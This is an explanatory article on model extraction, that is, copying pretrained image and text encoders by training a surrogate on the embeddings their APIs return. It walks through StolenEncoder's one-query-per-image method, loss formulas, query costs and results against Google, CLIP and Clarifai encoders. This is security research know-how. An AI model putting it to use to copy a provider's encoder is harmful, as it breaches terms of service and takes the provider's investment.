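# Stealing pretrained encoders through the embeddings their APIs return

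## What an embedding endpoint returns and what copying the encoder means

An encoder is a machine-learning model that turns an input, such as a photograph or a paragraph of text, into a fixed-length list of numbers called an embedding. Inputs with similar content get similar embeddings, so other software can sort, search or classify inputs using only their embeddings. Several companies sell access to encoders through online embedding endpoints. A customer sends an input to the endpoint and gets back an embedding, while the encoder and its trained weights stay on the company's servers. In 2022, security researchers began to publish attacks in which a customer uses the returned embeddings to train a second encoder that does much the same work. This is a form of model extraction, also called model stealing.

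### From an input to a vector

An embedding from OpenAI's text-embedding-3-small is a list of 1,536 numbers, and one from the larger text-embedding-3-large has 3,072, according to OpenAI's developer guide, *Vector embeddings*. The guide's sample response begins −0.0069, −0.0053, −0.00005, −0.0240. Customers rarely care about individual numbers. They treat the whole list as a vector, an arrow in a space with one dimension per number, and measure how close two vectors are.

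The usual measure of closeness is cosine similarity, the cosine of the angle between two vectors *a* and *b*:

$$\cos(a,b) = \frac{a \cdot b}{\lVert a \rVert \, \lVert b \rVert}$$

The top of the fraction is the dot product (the sum of the products of the vectors' matching numbers), and the bottom is the product of their lengths. The value is 1 when the vectors point the same way, 0 when they are at right angles and −1 when they point in opposite directions. For example, the vectors (0.6, 0.8) and (0.8, 0.6) both have length 1, so their similarity is 0.48 + 0.48 = 0.96. The similarity between (0.6, 0.8) and (0.8, −0.6) is 0.48 − 0.48 = 0. OpenAI scales all its embeddings to length 1, so their similarity is just the dot product.

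Search uses this measure directly. In one of OpenAI's examples, the customer embeds a set of Amazon food reviews once and stores the vectors. When somebody searches for "delicious beans", the customer embeds the query with the same encoder, computes the cosine similarity between the query's vector and every stored vector, and shows the three reviews that score highest.

For classification, the customer must also train a small model on the embeddings. In OpenAI's example, the customer embeds 1,000 reviews with known star ratings, trains a classifier on 80% of the vectors to predict the ratings, and tests it on the rest. The classifier is a random forest, which takes a vote among many decision trees. It recognised one-star and five-star reviews much better than those in between. A variant that predicts the rating as a continuous number was off by 0.39 stars on average. Training either model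 leaves the encoder unchanged.

Researchers call jobs of this kind downstream tasks. *StolenEncoder* (Liu, Jia and colleagues, 2022), one of the first attacks on image encoders, describes the business as "encoder as a service" and distinguishes it from older services that return a classification, which reveals less than a vector does.

### How companies train encoders, and why it is expensive

Most of the encoders in this literature come from self-supervised learning, in which the training signal comes from the data, without labels. The most common kind for images is contrastive pretraining, and the standard example is SimCLR, which Google researchers published in 2020. SimCLR takes a batch of *N* images and makes two augmentations of each, which are copies with random changes that keep the content, such as a crop, a horizontal flip or a shift in colour. It trains the encoder to give similar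 vectors to two augmentations of the same image and dissimilar vectors to augmentations of different images.

A contrastive loss puts this into a form that a computer can minimise. During training a small additional network, the projection head, processes each vector further; developers usually throw it away afterwards. Write *z* for the head's output. For a matching pair *i* and *j* among the 2*N* augmented images, the loss is

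$$\ell_{i,j} = -\log \frac{\exp(\cos(z_i, z_j)/\tau)}{\sum_{k \neq i} \exp(\cos(z_i, z_k)/\tau)}$$

where τ, the temperature, is a constant that sets how sharply the loss reacts to differences in similarity. With two images in the batch there are four augmented versions, so each has one partner and two strangers. If the similarity to the partner is 0.9 and to each stranger 0.1, and τ is 0.5, the loss is about 0.34. If the partner scores only 0.1 as well, the loss rises to about 1.10. Training adjusts the encoder's weights to bring this number down over the whole dataset.

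OpenAI's CLIP, from 2021, applies the idea to images and text together, so that a picture and its caption form the matching pair.

The pairs cost nothing, since a program generates them or finds them on the web. Training is still expensive because of the quantity of data and the number of passes over it, and an attacker hopes to avoid that expense. According to figures quoted by Liu and colleagues, CLIP was trained on 400 million image-text pairs for 432 hours on 592 V100 graphics processors, or about 256,000 processor-hours. The small encoders that Liu and colleagues trained for their own experiments, on about 105,000 images of 32 by 32 pixels, took 26 hours on one processor, with 1,000 passes over the data. For text, *On the Difficulty of Defending Self-Supervised Learning against Model Extraction* (Dziedzic, Dhawan and colleagues, 2022) cites a 2020 estimate that training a large BERT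 model, a type of text encoder, can cost more than $1 million.

### What the attacker can see

A threat model sets out what an attacker can do, knows and wants. In attacks on encoders, the attacker has the same access as an ordinary customer and can send chosen inputs to the endpoint and receive vectors. Each input counts as one query, including an altered version of an image already sent. The attacker does not see the target encoder's weights or training data and may not know its architecture, meaning the type and arrangement of the network's layers.

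The attacker needs a surrogate dataset, a collection of unlabelled inputs used to query the target and train the copy. To test how closely this dataset has to resemble the target's own training data, Liu and colleagues used images from the target's training set, different images of the same kind, and images from another source, which was their default. They also assumed by default that the attacker does not know the target's architecture and picks a capable one for the copy. The attacker in their set-up does not need to know which contrastive method produced the target. Dziedzic and colleagues likewise consider attackers with and without knowledge of the architecture, the augmentations and the training data.

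The motives for copying an encoder are mostly commercial. An attacker could sell access to the copy, or use it in-house and stop paying for queries. Dziedzic and colleagues add that an attacker can also use a local copy to look for inputs that fool the target, or to try to extract private training data. Whatever the motive, the attacker wants to send few queries, because the provider charges for them.

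### What counts as a copy

*A Systematic Survey of Model Extraction Attacks and Defenses* (Zhao, Li and colleagues, 2025) separates attacks that replicate a model's function from attacks that recover its exact weights. For a simple model such as logistic regression, the survey reports, an attacker can set up equations and solve for the weights with one to four queries per weight. For large neural networks, the known methods of exact recovery need too many queries to be practical. Attacks on encoders therefore try to replicate the function. The attacker trains a new network until its vectors resemble the target's, but its weights can be entirely different. They must differ when the architectures differ, as in Liu and colleagues' default experiment, where a 34-layer network copied an 18-layer one.

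A copy of the function can be useful, meaning that classifiers or search systems built on it perform well, or faithful, meaning that it leads to the same answers as the target, including the same mistakes. A useful copy is enough for someone who just wants a cheap encoder. Someone who wants to test an attack on the copy before trying it on the target needs a faithful one, because an input that causes an error in the copy matters only if it also causes one in the target.

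The most common measure of usefulness is the accuracy ratio. The experimenter trains one classifier on the target's embeddings and another on the copy's, tests both on the same downstream task, and divides the copy's accuracy by the target's. If the classifier trained on the target's embeddings gets 80 of 100 test images right and the one trained on the copy's gets 76, the ratio is 76/80, or 95%.

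Agreement measures faithfulness as the share of test inputs on which the two classifiers give the same answer, right or wrong. Suppose that, in a test set of ten images, the first classifier errs on images 1 and 2, and the second on images 9 and 10. Both have an accuracy of 80%, so the accuracy ratio is 100%, but they give the same answer on only six images, so agreement is 60%.

This gap appeared in one of Liu and colleagues' experiments, on photographs of house numbers. The classifier on the target reached 56.97% accuracy and the classifier on the copy 73.50%, an accuracy ratio of 129%. The copy was useful, but it cannot have been very faithful on this task. On at least 16.5% of the test images, the second classifier was right where the first was wrong, so they agreed on at most about 83%. Liu and colleagues suspect that the attacker's surrogate images resembled house numbers more than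 the target's training images did. A high ratio can also come from an easy task. On MNIST, a collection of handwritten digits, the two classifiers scored 97.63% and 97.74%, but even simple classifiers that work on the raw pixels do well there. To see what the attacker could have achieved without the target, Liu and colleagues also trained an encoder on the surrogate dataset alone.

Search quality is measured separately, with nDCG@10 (normalised discounted cumulative gain over the first ten results). Each relevant document in the top ten gets 1/log₂(*p* + 1) points, where *p* is its position, so a document counts for less the further down it is. First place is worth 1 point, second 0.63, third 0.5 and fifth 0.39. The score for a search is the total divided by the total for the best possible ordering, multiplied by 100, and the scores are then averaged over many searches. If two documents are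 relevant to a search, the best ordering puts them first and second, for 1.63 points. A system built on the target that puts them first and third gets 1.5 points and scores 92. A system built on the copy that puts them second and fifth gets 1.02 points and scores 62. Like the accuracy ratio, nDCG@10 measures usefulness, so two systems can have the same score and rank quite different documents at the top.

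### Who sells embeddings, and on what terms

OpenAI announced its two current text encoders in January 2024 (*New embedding models and API updates*, 2024), so attackers have had more than two years to copy them. Its page for *text-embedding-3-large* still describes that model as the company's most capable. Google's newer gemini-embedding-2 places text, images, video, audio and documents in a single space, so a customer can search one kind of material with another. It returns 3,072 numbers by default (Google's *Embeddings* guide). Cohere's Embed v4 accepts text and images and returns between 256 and 1,536 numbers (*Announcing Embed Multimodal v4*). Voyage AI's *voyage-4-large* handles text and returns between 256 and 2,048.

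Google's *Gemini API Additional Terms of Service* (2026), in force since March 23, 2026, prohibit customers from using the service to develop models that compete with it, and from trying to "reverse engineer, extract or replicate any component of the Services". The terms give parameter weights as an example, but "replicate" looks broad enough to cover copying the encoder's function too.

OpenAI's Services Agreement of May 2025 barred customers from using output to develop competing models, but it made an exception for models "primarily intended to categorize, classify, or organize data", and named embeddings and classifiers as examples. Customers could train these models if they did not distribute them or offer them commercially to others. The exception did not apply to a separate clause banning reverse engineering, which the agreement defined to include "model extraction or stealing attacks".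 So a company that trained a private encoder on OpenAI's vectors could have cited the exception, and OpenAI could have answered with the extraction clause. Selling the copy would have broken the agreement on either reading. A newer version took effect on January 1, 2026, according to ConductAtlas (2026), a site that tracks changes in companies' terms.

Such terms give a provider grounds to close an account or sue, but they don't prevent a customer from collecting the vectors. They also bind only those who accept them. OpenAI's guide tells customers that they own their embeddings and may share them online. Someone who downloads published embeddings and the texts they were made from could train an encoder on them without ever querying OpenAI.

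Researchers who test these attacks work under the same contracts. In *Regulatory gray areas of LLM Terms*, Muir, Burnat and Joinson (2026) compared the November 2025 terms of Anthropic, DeepSeek, Google, OpenAI and xAI. They found that the restrictions varied substantially in strictness and specificity, and they list security research among the fields that the terms particularly complicate.

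## Why a vector gives more away than a label

A classifier that sorts images into ten classes returns one of ten labels, so each answer carries at most log₂ 10 ≈ 3.3 bits of information. Some of the encoders that Dziedzic and colleagues attacked return 512 numbers. At the usual 32 bits per number, one answer is 16,384 bits long. From 50,000 queries, an attacker would get at most 21 kilobytes of information from labels, compared with 102 megabytes of embeddings. Dziedzic and colleagues suspected that this difference makes encoders easier to steal than classifiers.

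Services can also return something between a label and an embedding. *Polynomial Time Cryptanalytic Extraction of Deep Neural Networks in the Hard-Label Setting* (Carlini, Chávez-Saab and colleagues, 2024) uses a five-step scale, from the winning label alone to the network's raw output scores for every class. For ten classes, raw scores at 32 bits each take 320 bits, about a hundred times as much as the label but still far less than the embedding.

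### Why the count is too high

The numbers in an embedding are partly redundant, and most of their digits hardly matter to a customer. Kisako, Tsukagoshi and Sasano (2026), in *When Is 0.1% Enough?*, measured how much of a text embedding they could discard. One encoder they tested, Qwen3-Embedding-8B, returns 4,096 numbers, or 131,072 bits. They kept only the first 64 numbers and rounded each to one of four values, which leaves 128 bits. Classifiers trained on these shortened embeddings kept 99% of their original score, but search kept only about 71%. With 512 numbers at two bits each, or 1,024 bits, search kept 95%.

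Correlation between the dimensions explains part of this. The intrinsic dimension of a set of vectors is how many numbers are needed to locate a point on the surface where they lie. For a crumpled sheet of paper it is two, even though the sheet takes up three-dimensional space. In *Redundancy, Isotropy, and Intrinsic Dimensionality of Prompt-based Text Embeddings*, Tsukagoshi and Sasano (2025) estimated it for embeddings of 10,000 Wikipedia texts, using the distances between each vector and its two nearest neighbours. For E5-mistral, which also returns 4,096 numbers, the estimate was about 13 with a prompt for clustering and about 51 with a prompt for search queries.

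So a few hundred bits may be a better guess at what a customer uses than 16,384 or 131,072. Even 128 bits is 39 times what a ten-class label can carry. But the compression results measure what a customer needs to classify or search, and an attacker may be able to use digits that a customer can discard. The attacks that recover a network's exact weights, described below, depend on very precise outputs.

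### A linear encoder with six weights

A toy encoder makes the difference in kind easier to see. Suppose that it turns three numbers into two by multiplying them by a fixed matrix:

$$y = Wx, \qquad W = \begin{pmatrix} 2 & -1 & 0 \\ 1 & 3 & 1 \end{pmatrix}$$

The attacker knows that the encoder is linear but doesn't know the six weights in its matrix *W*. The input (1, 0, 0) returns the first column of *W*, which is (2, 1). The inputs (0, 1, 0) and (0, 0, 1) return the other two columns, (−1, 3) and (0, 1). Any three inputs will work if none is a linear combination of the other two. If the attacker makes the inputs the columns of a matrix *X* and the corresponding outputs the columns of *Y*, then *W* = *YX*⁻¹. The copy then gives the right output for every input. With only the first two queries, the attacker would know nothing about the third column and could predict the output only when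 the third input number is zero.

Knowledge distillation means training one model, the student, on the outputs of another, the teacher. *Towards Understanding Knowledge Distillation* (2021) proves that, in the linear case, the student recovers the teacher's exact weights if it has at least as many training examples as input dimensions. With fewer examples, under minor assumptions, it finds the best approximation they allow. *Dataset distillation for memorized data* (2025) finds the same kind of threshold for a simple classifier when the student is trained on the teacher's raw scores. The student can identify the teacher once the matrix of inputs becomes invertible.

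If the service instead returns only a label ("1" if the first output is larger, "2" otherwise), the same three queries return 1, 2 and 2. The label depends only on the sign of the difference between the two outputs, which is *x*₁ − 4*x*₂ − *x*₃. A different encoder, with (1, −4, −1) as its first row and zeros as its second, gives the same label on every input, so an attacker can't distinguish the two encoders with any number of queries.

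The attacker can still learn something from labels by choosing the queries well. For inputs of the form (*t*, 1, 0), the label changes from 2 to 1 as *t* passes 4. If the attacker starts with the range from 0 to 8 and always queries the midpoint, each query halves the range and yields one bit, so ten queries locate the crossing point to within 0.008. The crossing point gives the ratio between two of the difference's three coefficients.

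Scaling embeddings to length 1, as OpenAI does, removes some information. In the toy case the attacker would need five well-chosen queries instead of three, because a two-number vector of fixed length is fully described by one number, its angle. Those five queries would determine *W* up to an overall factor, which has no effect on the scaled vectors.

### What a nonlinear network takes away

Neural networks are not linear. A common building block, the ReLU, passes positive numbers on and replaces negative ones with zero. For example, a simple encoder might take a single number *x* and return max(0, *x* − 5). An attacker who sends 1, 2 and 3 gets 0 each time and might conclude that the encoder always returns 0, but it does so only for inputs up to 5.

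A large ReLU network behaves the same way in many dimensions. It divides the input space into a huge number of cells, and within each cell it is a linear map plus a constant. The attacker could solve for the map in one cell as in the toy case, but that solution does not carry over directly to the next cell. According to *A Theoretical Analysis of Soft-Label vs Hard-Label Training in Neural Networks* (2024), results for linear students also apply only when the student and the teacher share the same features, meaning the same internal description of the input, and those features are exactly what someone copying an encoder is trying to obtain.

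Numeric outputs still help because the attacker can use them to find the borders between cells. As the attacker moves the input along a straight line, the output's slope changes abruptly at each border. Carlini and colleagues explain that at these points the input to some ReLU inside the network is exactly zero. With enough of these points, the attacker can set up a system of equations for the weights. Labels do not change at most borders, so an attacker who sees only labels misses most of them.

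For small networks, this is enough to recover the weights. In *Navigating the Deep*, Liu, Siproudhis and colleagues (2025) report that a 2020 attack extracted a 100,000-parameter network trained on handwritten digits, using about 3 million (2^21.5) queries. Their own attack worked on networks with eight hidden layers of only eight neurons each, and closely reproduced the output on about three quarters of the input space. It could not recover some weights because no query of the kind it uses could reveal them.

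Exact recovery is also possible from labels alone, because the borders between classes bend where they cross from one cell into another. Carlini and colleagues reported recovering a network of 935,370 parameters this way. However, *End-to-End Hard-Label Cryptanalytic Model Extraction Using Efficient Sign Recovery* (Ito, Miura and Todo, 2026) points out that one step of the Carlini team's experiments on trained networks used the target's internal state. Ito and colleagues extracted trained networks with four or six hidden layers of 16 neurons without that access, using between 5 billion and 106 billion queries. The smallest of these networks has about 13,500 parameters. Extracting it took some 1,800 times as many queries as the 2020 attack used on a network about a seventh of the size, though part of the difference is due to its greater depth. Depth can be a serious obstacle for label-only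 attacks. *Is the Hard-Label Cryptanalytic Model Extraction Really Polynomial?* (2025) found that some neurons almost never switch off, and that observing them switched off gets exponentially harder with depth.

None of this transfers directly to commercial encoders. The attack in *Navigating the Deep* assumes a fully connected ReLU network of known architecture that accepts any numbers as input and returns its raw output in 64-bit precision. An image endpoint accepts only pixels, and its architecture may be undisclosed. A trained copy is not guaranteed to match the encoder on inputs that weren't queried, so only experiments can show how much better vectors work than labels.

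### Tests on the same encoder

Attacks on classifiers came before attacks on encoders. Tramèr and colleagues copied models through commercial prediction services in 2016, and Knockoff Nets did the same for image classifiers in 2019. *Can't Steal?* (Sha, He and colleagues, 2022) compared theft from a classifier's outputs with theft from embeddings. They attacked an encoder trained with SimCLR on CIFAR10, a collection of small photographs in ten classes. To get labels, they added a final layer that sorted the embeddings into those classes. One attacker saw only the predicted label, and another saw the embedding.

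When the attackers queried with CIFAR10 images, the copy made from embeddings gave the same answer as the target on 78.5% of test images, and the copy made from labels did so on 71.2%. When they queried with photographs of house numbers from the SVHN collection, agreement fell to 50.7% for embeddings and 19.2% for labels. With pictures of clothing, agreement for labels fell to 18.2%. Random guessing among ten classes would give about 10%.

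Sha and colleagues also tried making a copy from posteriors, the probabilities that a classifier assigns to each class. Here the attacker queried with STL10, a set of photographs of objects similar to those in CIFAR10. The copy made from posteriors reached 35.9% accuracy, and the copy made from embeddings reached 50.0%.

Dziedzic and colleagues ran a similar comparison and tested the copies on several downstream tasks. Their target was again a SimCLR encoder trained on CIFAR10, and the labels came from a final layer fitted to CIFAR10. The figures are accuracies in per cent:

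| Encoder | CIFAR10 | STL10 | SVHN |
|---|---|---|---|
| Target | 79.0 | 67.9 | 65.1 |
| Copy made from embeddings | 75.5 | 64.6 | 69.6 |
| Copy made from labels | 66.9 | 56.0 | 38.1 |

The copy made from embeddings came within four points of the target on CIFAR10 and STL10 and beat it on SVHN. The copy made from labels trailed it by 8.6 points on each of the first two tasks and by 31.5 points on SVHN.

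### How fair the comparison is

The SVHN column is the least fair to the label attack. The classifier that supplied the labels was trained on CIFAR10, so nothing in its training encouraged the final layer to preserve the features that distinguish a 3 from an 8. An encoder trained on those labels inherits that limitation. The comparison is still relevant to someone buying an encoder, because encoders are meant to serve many tasks. But the 31.5-point gap reflects both the extra information in an embedding and the mismatch between the classifier's task and SVHN. The CIFAR10 column is a better test of the first effect because the labels come from a classifier trained for that task, and the embedding attack still wins by 8.6 points.

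The embedding attack also benefits from how experimenters score the copies. Before testing a copy made from embeddings, they train a new final layer on labelled images. In the experiment by Sha and colleagues, the thief with embeddings therefore saw labelled images from the downstream task, whichever images the queries used. A thief who relied only on stolen labels had no such help. Dziedzic and colleagues checked this by giving the copy made from labels a new final layer too, and the table shows that version. The new layer raised its accuracy on CIFAR10 by only 1.3 points, from 65.6%.

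Dziedzic and colleagues' comparison does not settle what caused the larger gap that Sha and colleagues found with house-number queries, because it did not isolate the effect of such unfamiliar queries. Sha and colleagues tested on CIFAR10, the labelling classifier's own task, so an unfamiliar task cannot explain the gap. A more likely cause is that labels become nearly useless on unfamiliar images. A classifier of animals and vehicles has to put every house number into one of its ten classes, and it may put most of them into the same one. If it labelled 90% of them as frogs and spread the rest evenly over the other nine classes, each label would carry only about 0.8 bits of information on average, and would provide little information about real frogs. An embedding of the same photograph still records how its edges, colours and shapes compare with those of other images. The new final layer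 probably contributes to the gap too, but its share cannot be determined from these figures.

Richer outputs do not always make better training data. *What Score Distillation Transfers to Compact Dense Retrievers* (2026) studied small text encoders trained on the similarity scores of a much larger one. When the larger encoder picked the candidate documents, choosing ones close to the known right answer, its scores for them were nearly tied, and training on those scores worked no better than telling the small encoder which document was relevant. When candidates were chosen by word overlap instead, training on the scores did adapt the small encoders to the document collection. The study used similarity scores rather than whole embeddings and did not involve model theft, but the same limit could apply to an attacker whose queries are so alike that the target returns almost the same vector for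 each.

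## How StolenEncoder copies an image encoder with one query per image

In StolenEncoder, a 2022 attack by Liu and colleagues, the attacker buys one vector per image and reuses it for every altered version of that image needed in training. The attack builds on the observation that if an endpoint returns almost the same vector for an image and a slightly altered version of it, paying for the second vector gains the attacker little.

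### The two losses

The attacker sends each image *x* in the surrogate dataset *D* to the endpoint once and stores the vector that comes back, *f*ₜ(*x*), where *f*ₜ is the target encoder. The rest of the attack runs on the attacker's own computer. The copy, *f*ₛ, starts with random weights. The first of two losses measures how far its vectors are from the stored ones:

$$L_1 = \frac{1}{|D|}\sum_{x \in D} d\big(f_t(x),\, f_s(x)\big)$$

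Here |*D*| is the number of images and *d* is a distance, by default the ordinary straight-line distance between two vectors.

A few thousand images are not enough to train a large network well in this way, so the attacker adds augmentations. Write *A*(*x*) for a random augmentation of *x*. The obvious second loss compares the two encoders on the augmented image:

$$L_2' = \frac{1}{|D|}\sum_{x \in D} d\big(f_t(A(x)),\, f_s(A(x))\big)$$

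But each *f*ₜ(*A*(*x*)) costs another query. StolenEncoder puts the stored vector of the original image in its place:

$$L_2 = \frac{1}{|D|}\sum_{x \in D} d\big(f_t(x),\, f_s(A(x))\big), \qquad L = L_1 + \lambda L_2$$

The weight λ is 20 by default, so the augmented images dominate the loss. Suppose the target returned (0.6, 0.8) for a photograph, and the half-trained copy returns (0.5, 0.7) for the photograph and (0.3, 0.9) for its mirror image. The copy's embeddings are 0.14 and 0.32 away from the target's, so the loss is 0.14 + 20 × 0.32, or about 6.5, of which the mirror image contributes 6.4.

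The attacker trains the copy in repeated passes over the dataset, called epochs. In each epoch, the attacker takes the images in batches of 64, makes a new random variant of each image (by flipping it, shifting its colours or converting it to grey), computes both losses and adjusts the copy's weights slightly to reduce their sum. After 100 epochs, the copy has trained on 100 random variants of each image, all with the same stored vector as the target.

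With *L*₂′, the attacker queries the API for |*D*| original images and then for |*D*| augmentations in each of *e* epochs, which makes (*e* + 1)|*D*| queries. For 2,500 images and 100 epochs, that is 252,500 queries. With *L*₂ it is 2,500 however long the training lasts, so longer training can improve the copy without more queries. On GTSRB, a collection of German traffic signs in 43 classes, Liu and colleagues raised the copy's accuracy from 79.43% to 81.74% by training for 200 epochs instead of 100. The target encoder's accuracy was 80.67%.

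### Does an augmented image keep its vector?

The attack depends on *f*ₜ(*A*(*x*)) being close to *f*ₜ(*x*). Contrastive pretraining gives some reason to expect this, but SimCLR rewards similarity in the projection head's output, and the endpoint returns the head's input. The target's training images may also look quite unlike the attacker's.

If the approximation is poor but training still drives *L*₂ to zero, the copy returns *f*ₜ(*x*) for the augmented image, while the target would return *f*ₜ(*A*(*x*)). The copy's error is the distance between these two vectors, and further training on the stored vectors cannot remove it.

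Wu, Ma and colleagues (2023), in *Refine, Discriminate and Align*, argue that this distance is often too large to ignore. They cropped and altered five images to make 500 patches from each, ran the patches through an encoder trained on CIFAR10, and plotted the vectors in two dimensions. Some patches landed far from the others of the same image, or close to those of a different one. In a second test, the vectors of 50 patches were much less similar to the original image's vector than to their own average. The second result is weak evidence, because an average is almost always close to the vectors that went into it. Both tests used cropping, which can remove the object from the picture, but StolenEncoder doesn't crop by default.

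Liu and colleagues tested the approximation more directly by querying the target with all the augmentations to see whether the copy improved. They used 2,500 images and a target trained on CIFAR10. The copy scored 79.11% on GTSRB with 252,500 queries and 79.17% with 2,500, a difference of about eight of the 12,630 test images. That is smaller than the difference between the two figures they report for StolenEncoder in this setting, 79.17% and 79.43%, so the approximation did no measurable harm here.

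The shortcut may even help, because a copy trained with *L*₂ learns to ignore flips and colour shifts altogether, which usually helps in recognising objects. A copy trained with *L*₂′ instead learns to reproduce the target's small reactions to them. If so, the shortcut makes the copy less faithful to the target but no less useful, and this experiment measured only usefulness.

### What the stolen vectors add

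The same experiment included two more encoders. For one, the attacker matched the stored vectors without any augmentation, using *L*₁ alone. For the other, the attacker sent no queries and pretrained an encoder on the surrogate images with SimCLR. The figures are accuracies on GTSRB in per cent, and the target's is 80.67:

| Method | 1,500 images | 2,500 images | Queries for 2,500 images |
|---|---|---|---|
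| Pretraining without theft | 66.42 | 71.40 | 0 |
| Matching without augmentation | 44.47 | 51.50 | 2,500 |
| Querying every augmentation | 76.71 | 79.11 | 252,500 |
| StolenEncoder | 77.73 | 79.17 | 2,500 |

Plain matching, which simply trains a network to reproduce the 2,500 collected vectors, did about 20 points worse than no theft at all. The copy was a ResNet34, which has 21.3 million weights, and a network of that size can fit 2,500 vectors closely without learning much about other images.

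The 20-point gap mostly reflects SimCLR's heavy use of augmentations, which plain matching doesn't use, so it doesn't show that the target's vectors were worthless. StolenEncoder and the encoder pretrained without theft both use augmentations, so comparing them better shows what the vectors contribute. StolenEncoder was ahead by 7.8 points with 2,500 images and by 11.3 points with 1,500. The extra 1,000 images improved the encoder pretrained without theft by 5.0 points and the stolen one by only 1.4. Theft therefore seems to help most when the attacker has few images, though two dataset sizes are too few to predict how many images the encoder pretrained without theft would need to catch up.

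Direct matching is still used for other kinds of data. *A Systematic Study of Model Extraction Attacks on Graph Foundation Models* (2025) describes an attack on encoders for graphs, which are networks of linked items. The attacker minimises the squared distance between the copy's vectors and the target's. This avoids contrastive pretraining, which needs large batches and many more training steps.

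### What the attacker can do without

The attacker does not need the target's training images. When the target was trained on CIFAR10, the copy scored 78.81% on GTSRB if the surrogate dataset was a sample of those training images, 78.84% if it was other CIFAR10 images, and 79.43% if it came from ImageNet, a large collection of everyday photographs. The source of the surrogate images also changed the score by less than one percentage point for targets trained on STL10 or on Food101, a set of food photographs.

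ImageNet is a mild test of unfamiliar data, though, because its images cover such a wide range of subjects. Wu and colleagues tried narrower surrogate datasets with their own attack, which also trains a copy on stored vectors. The copy reached 81.33% accuracy on CIFAR10 using 2,500 CIFAR10 images, but only 63.63% using 2,500 photographs of house numbers. Variety in the surrogate dataset probably matters more than similarity to the target's dataset.

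The attacker also doesn't need to know the target's architecture. Liu and colleagues attacked targets with seven different architectures, using a ResNet34 for the copy each time. On GTSRB, each copy scored either above its target or within about two points of it. The copy's architecture does matter, though, and a copy with a less capable architecture than its target's scored lower than the target.

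The contrastive method used to train the target also made little difference. Against targets trained with MoCo, an alternative to SimCLR that compares each image with a running queue of earlier ones, the copies scored between about one point below the target and three points above. The choice of augmentations had a larger effect. Liu and colleagues tried all 15 combinations of four augmentations. The worst, cropping with conversion to grey, scored 71.47% and the best scored 79.94%, compared with 51.50% for no augmentation.

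### Encoders from Google, OpenAI and Clarifai

Liu and colleagues then attacked three encoders that other organisations had trained. Two were public: a SimCLR encoder that Google had trained on the 1.3 million images of ImageNet, and the image encoder from OpenAI's CLIP. The researchers limited themselves to querying these two. The third belonged to Clarifai, which sold access to it through an API and had not disclosed its architecture, training data or input size. They notified Clarifai of the vulnerability.

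The surrogate images came from STL10 in all three cases. The attack used 64,058 of them against Google's encoder, all 113,000 against CLIP and 5,000 against Clarifai's encoder, where the queries cost $16. Each cell gives the accuracy with the target and then with the copy, in per cent:

| Target encoder | MNIST | Fashion-MNIST | SVHN | GTSRB |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Google, ImageNet | 98.18 / 98.70 | 91.49 / 89.91 | 72.73 / 78.56 | 75.29 / 76.96 |
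| OpenAI, CLIP | 98.66 / 96.56 | 90.37 / 84.75 | 70.87 / 71.27 | 80.46 / 74.50 |
| Clarifai | 97.39 / 97.04 | 89.57 / 88.15 | 67.21 / 68.42 | 61.00 / 58.16 |

The lowest accuracy ratio is 93%, for CLIP on traffic signs. The surrogate dataset for CLIP was less than 0.03% the size of CLIP's training data. The Clarifai result is the most relevant to a company that sells embeddings, because the attack worked against a live commercial service that the attackers knew almost nothing about.

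These tests did not compare the copy of CLIP with an encoder pretrained without theft. A rough substitute is one of the small targets from the earlier experiments, a SimCLR encoder trained on 105,000 STL10 images, nearly the same images used to copy CLIP. It scored 97.63% on MNIST, 89.98% on Fashion-MNIST and 74.97% on GTSRB, better than the copy on all three. The copy did better only on SVHN, with 71.27% against 56.97%. The comparison is imprecise because the encoders had different architectures and input sizes (32 by 32 pixels for the small encoder, 224 by 224 for the copy). Still, someone with the STL10 images and no access to CLIP could have done about as well on most of these tasks.

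### What a high accuracy ratio can hide

In *High Accuracy and High Fidelity Extraction of Neural Networks*, Jagielski, Carlini and colleagues (2019) call usefulness "task accuracy" and faithfulness "fidelity". They consider task accuracy the easiest goal for an attacker and point out that it conflicts with fidelity whenever the target is imperfect.

The accuracy ratio concerns only the easiest goal. If the classifier on the target has accuracy *a* and the one on the copy has accuracy *b*, their agreement can lie anywhere in this range:

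$$a + b - 1 \;\le\; \text{agreement} \;\le\; 1 - |a - b|$$

Agreement is at its lower limit when the two classifiers never err on the same image. For StolenEncoder on GTSRB, accuracies of 80.67% and 79.43% give a ratio of 98%, but agreement could be anywhere from 60% to 99%. On SVHN, the other two small targets had ratios of 125% and 129%, similar to the one described earlier, and agreement again could not exceed about 85%. On MNIST, two classifiers that each score 98% must agree on at least 96% of the images even if their encoders are unrelated, so high agreement on such an easy task would not be evidence of copying either.

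A poor target can also inflate the ratio. Liu and colleagues attacked seven architectures, including VGG19, an older design. The VGG19 target trained on CIFAR10 scored only 26.88% on GTSRB and its copy scored 41.69%, for a ratio of 155%, one of the attack's highest. But an encoder pretrained on the same number of ImageNet images, without theft, scored 71.40%, about 30 points more than the copy. Wu and colleagues report a ratio of 213% for their own attack on SVHN, where the target scored 27.54% and the copy 58.54%.

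Even with a good target, the accuracy ratio should be compared with what the attacker could achieve without theft. On GTSRB, the encoder pretrained on 2,500 images without theft already has a ratio of 89%, compared with 98% for StolenEncoder. The theft therefore closed 84% of the accuracy gap between the attacker's own encoder and the target, which is still a strong result. Liu and colleagues report this baseline only for GTSRB.

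The other three tasks may be so easy that the baseline is not far behind. Fashion-MNIST, for example, consists of small grey pictures of clothing in ten classes. *Fashion-MNIST* (Xiao, Rasul and Vollgraf, 2017) tested standard classifiers on the raw pixels of these pictures and of MNIST. The best, support vector machines, reached 97.8% on MNIST and 89.7% on Fashion-MNIST, about the same as classifiers built on most of the target encoders. A random forest reached 87.3% on Fashion-MNIST, which is higher than the 84.75% reached with the copy of CLIP, even though that copy has an accuracy ratio of 94%.

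These tasks can hardly distinguish a strong encoder from a weak one. CLIP was trained on 8,000 times as many images as one of the small target encoders in the earlier experiments, which was trained on 50,000 CIFAR10 images. Yet CLIP beats that encoder by less than one point on each of MNIST and Fashion-MNIST, and trails it by 0.2 points on GTSRB. Most of whatever CLIP gained from its much larger training set does not show up in these scores, so a copy could lack it and still get a high ratio.

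Copes can do worse on harder tasks. Dziedzic and colleagues used a related attack to copy an ImageNet encoder and tested the copies on Fashion-MNIST and CIFAR100, which has 100 classes. A copy made by plain matching with 50,000 ImageNet training images had an accuracy ratio of 92% on Fashion-MNIST and 24% on CIFAR100. The copy made with the most queries, 250,000, used a contrastive loss and reached 98% on Fashion-MNIST and 80% on CIFAR100.

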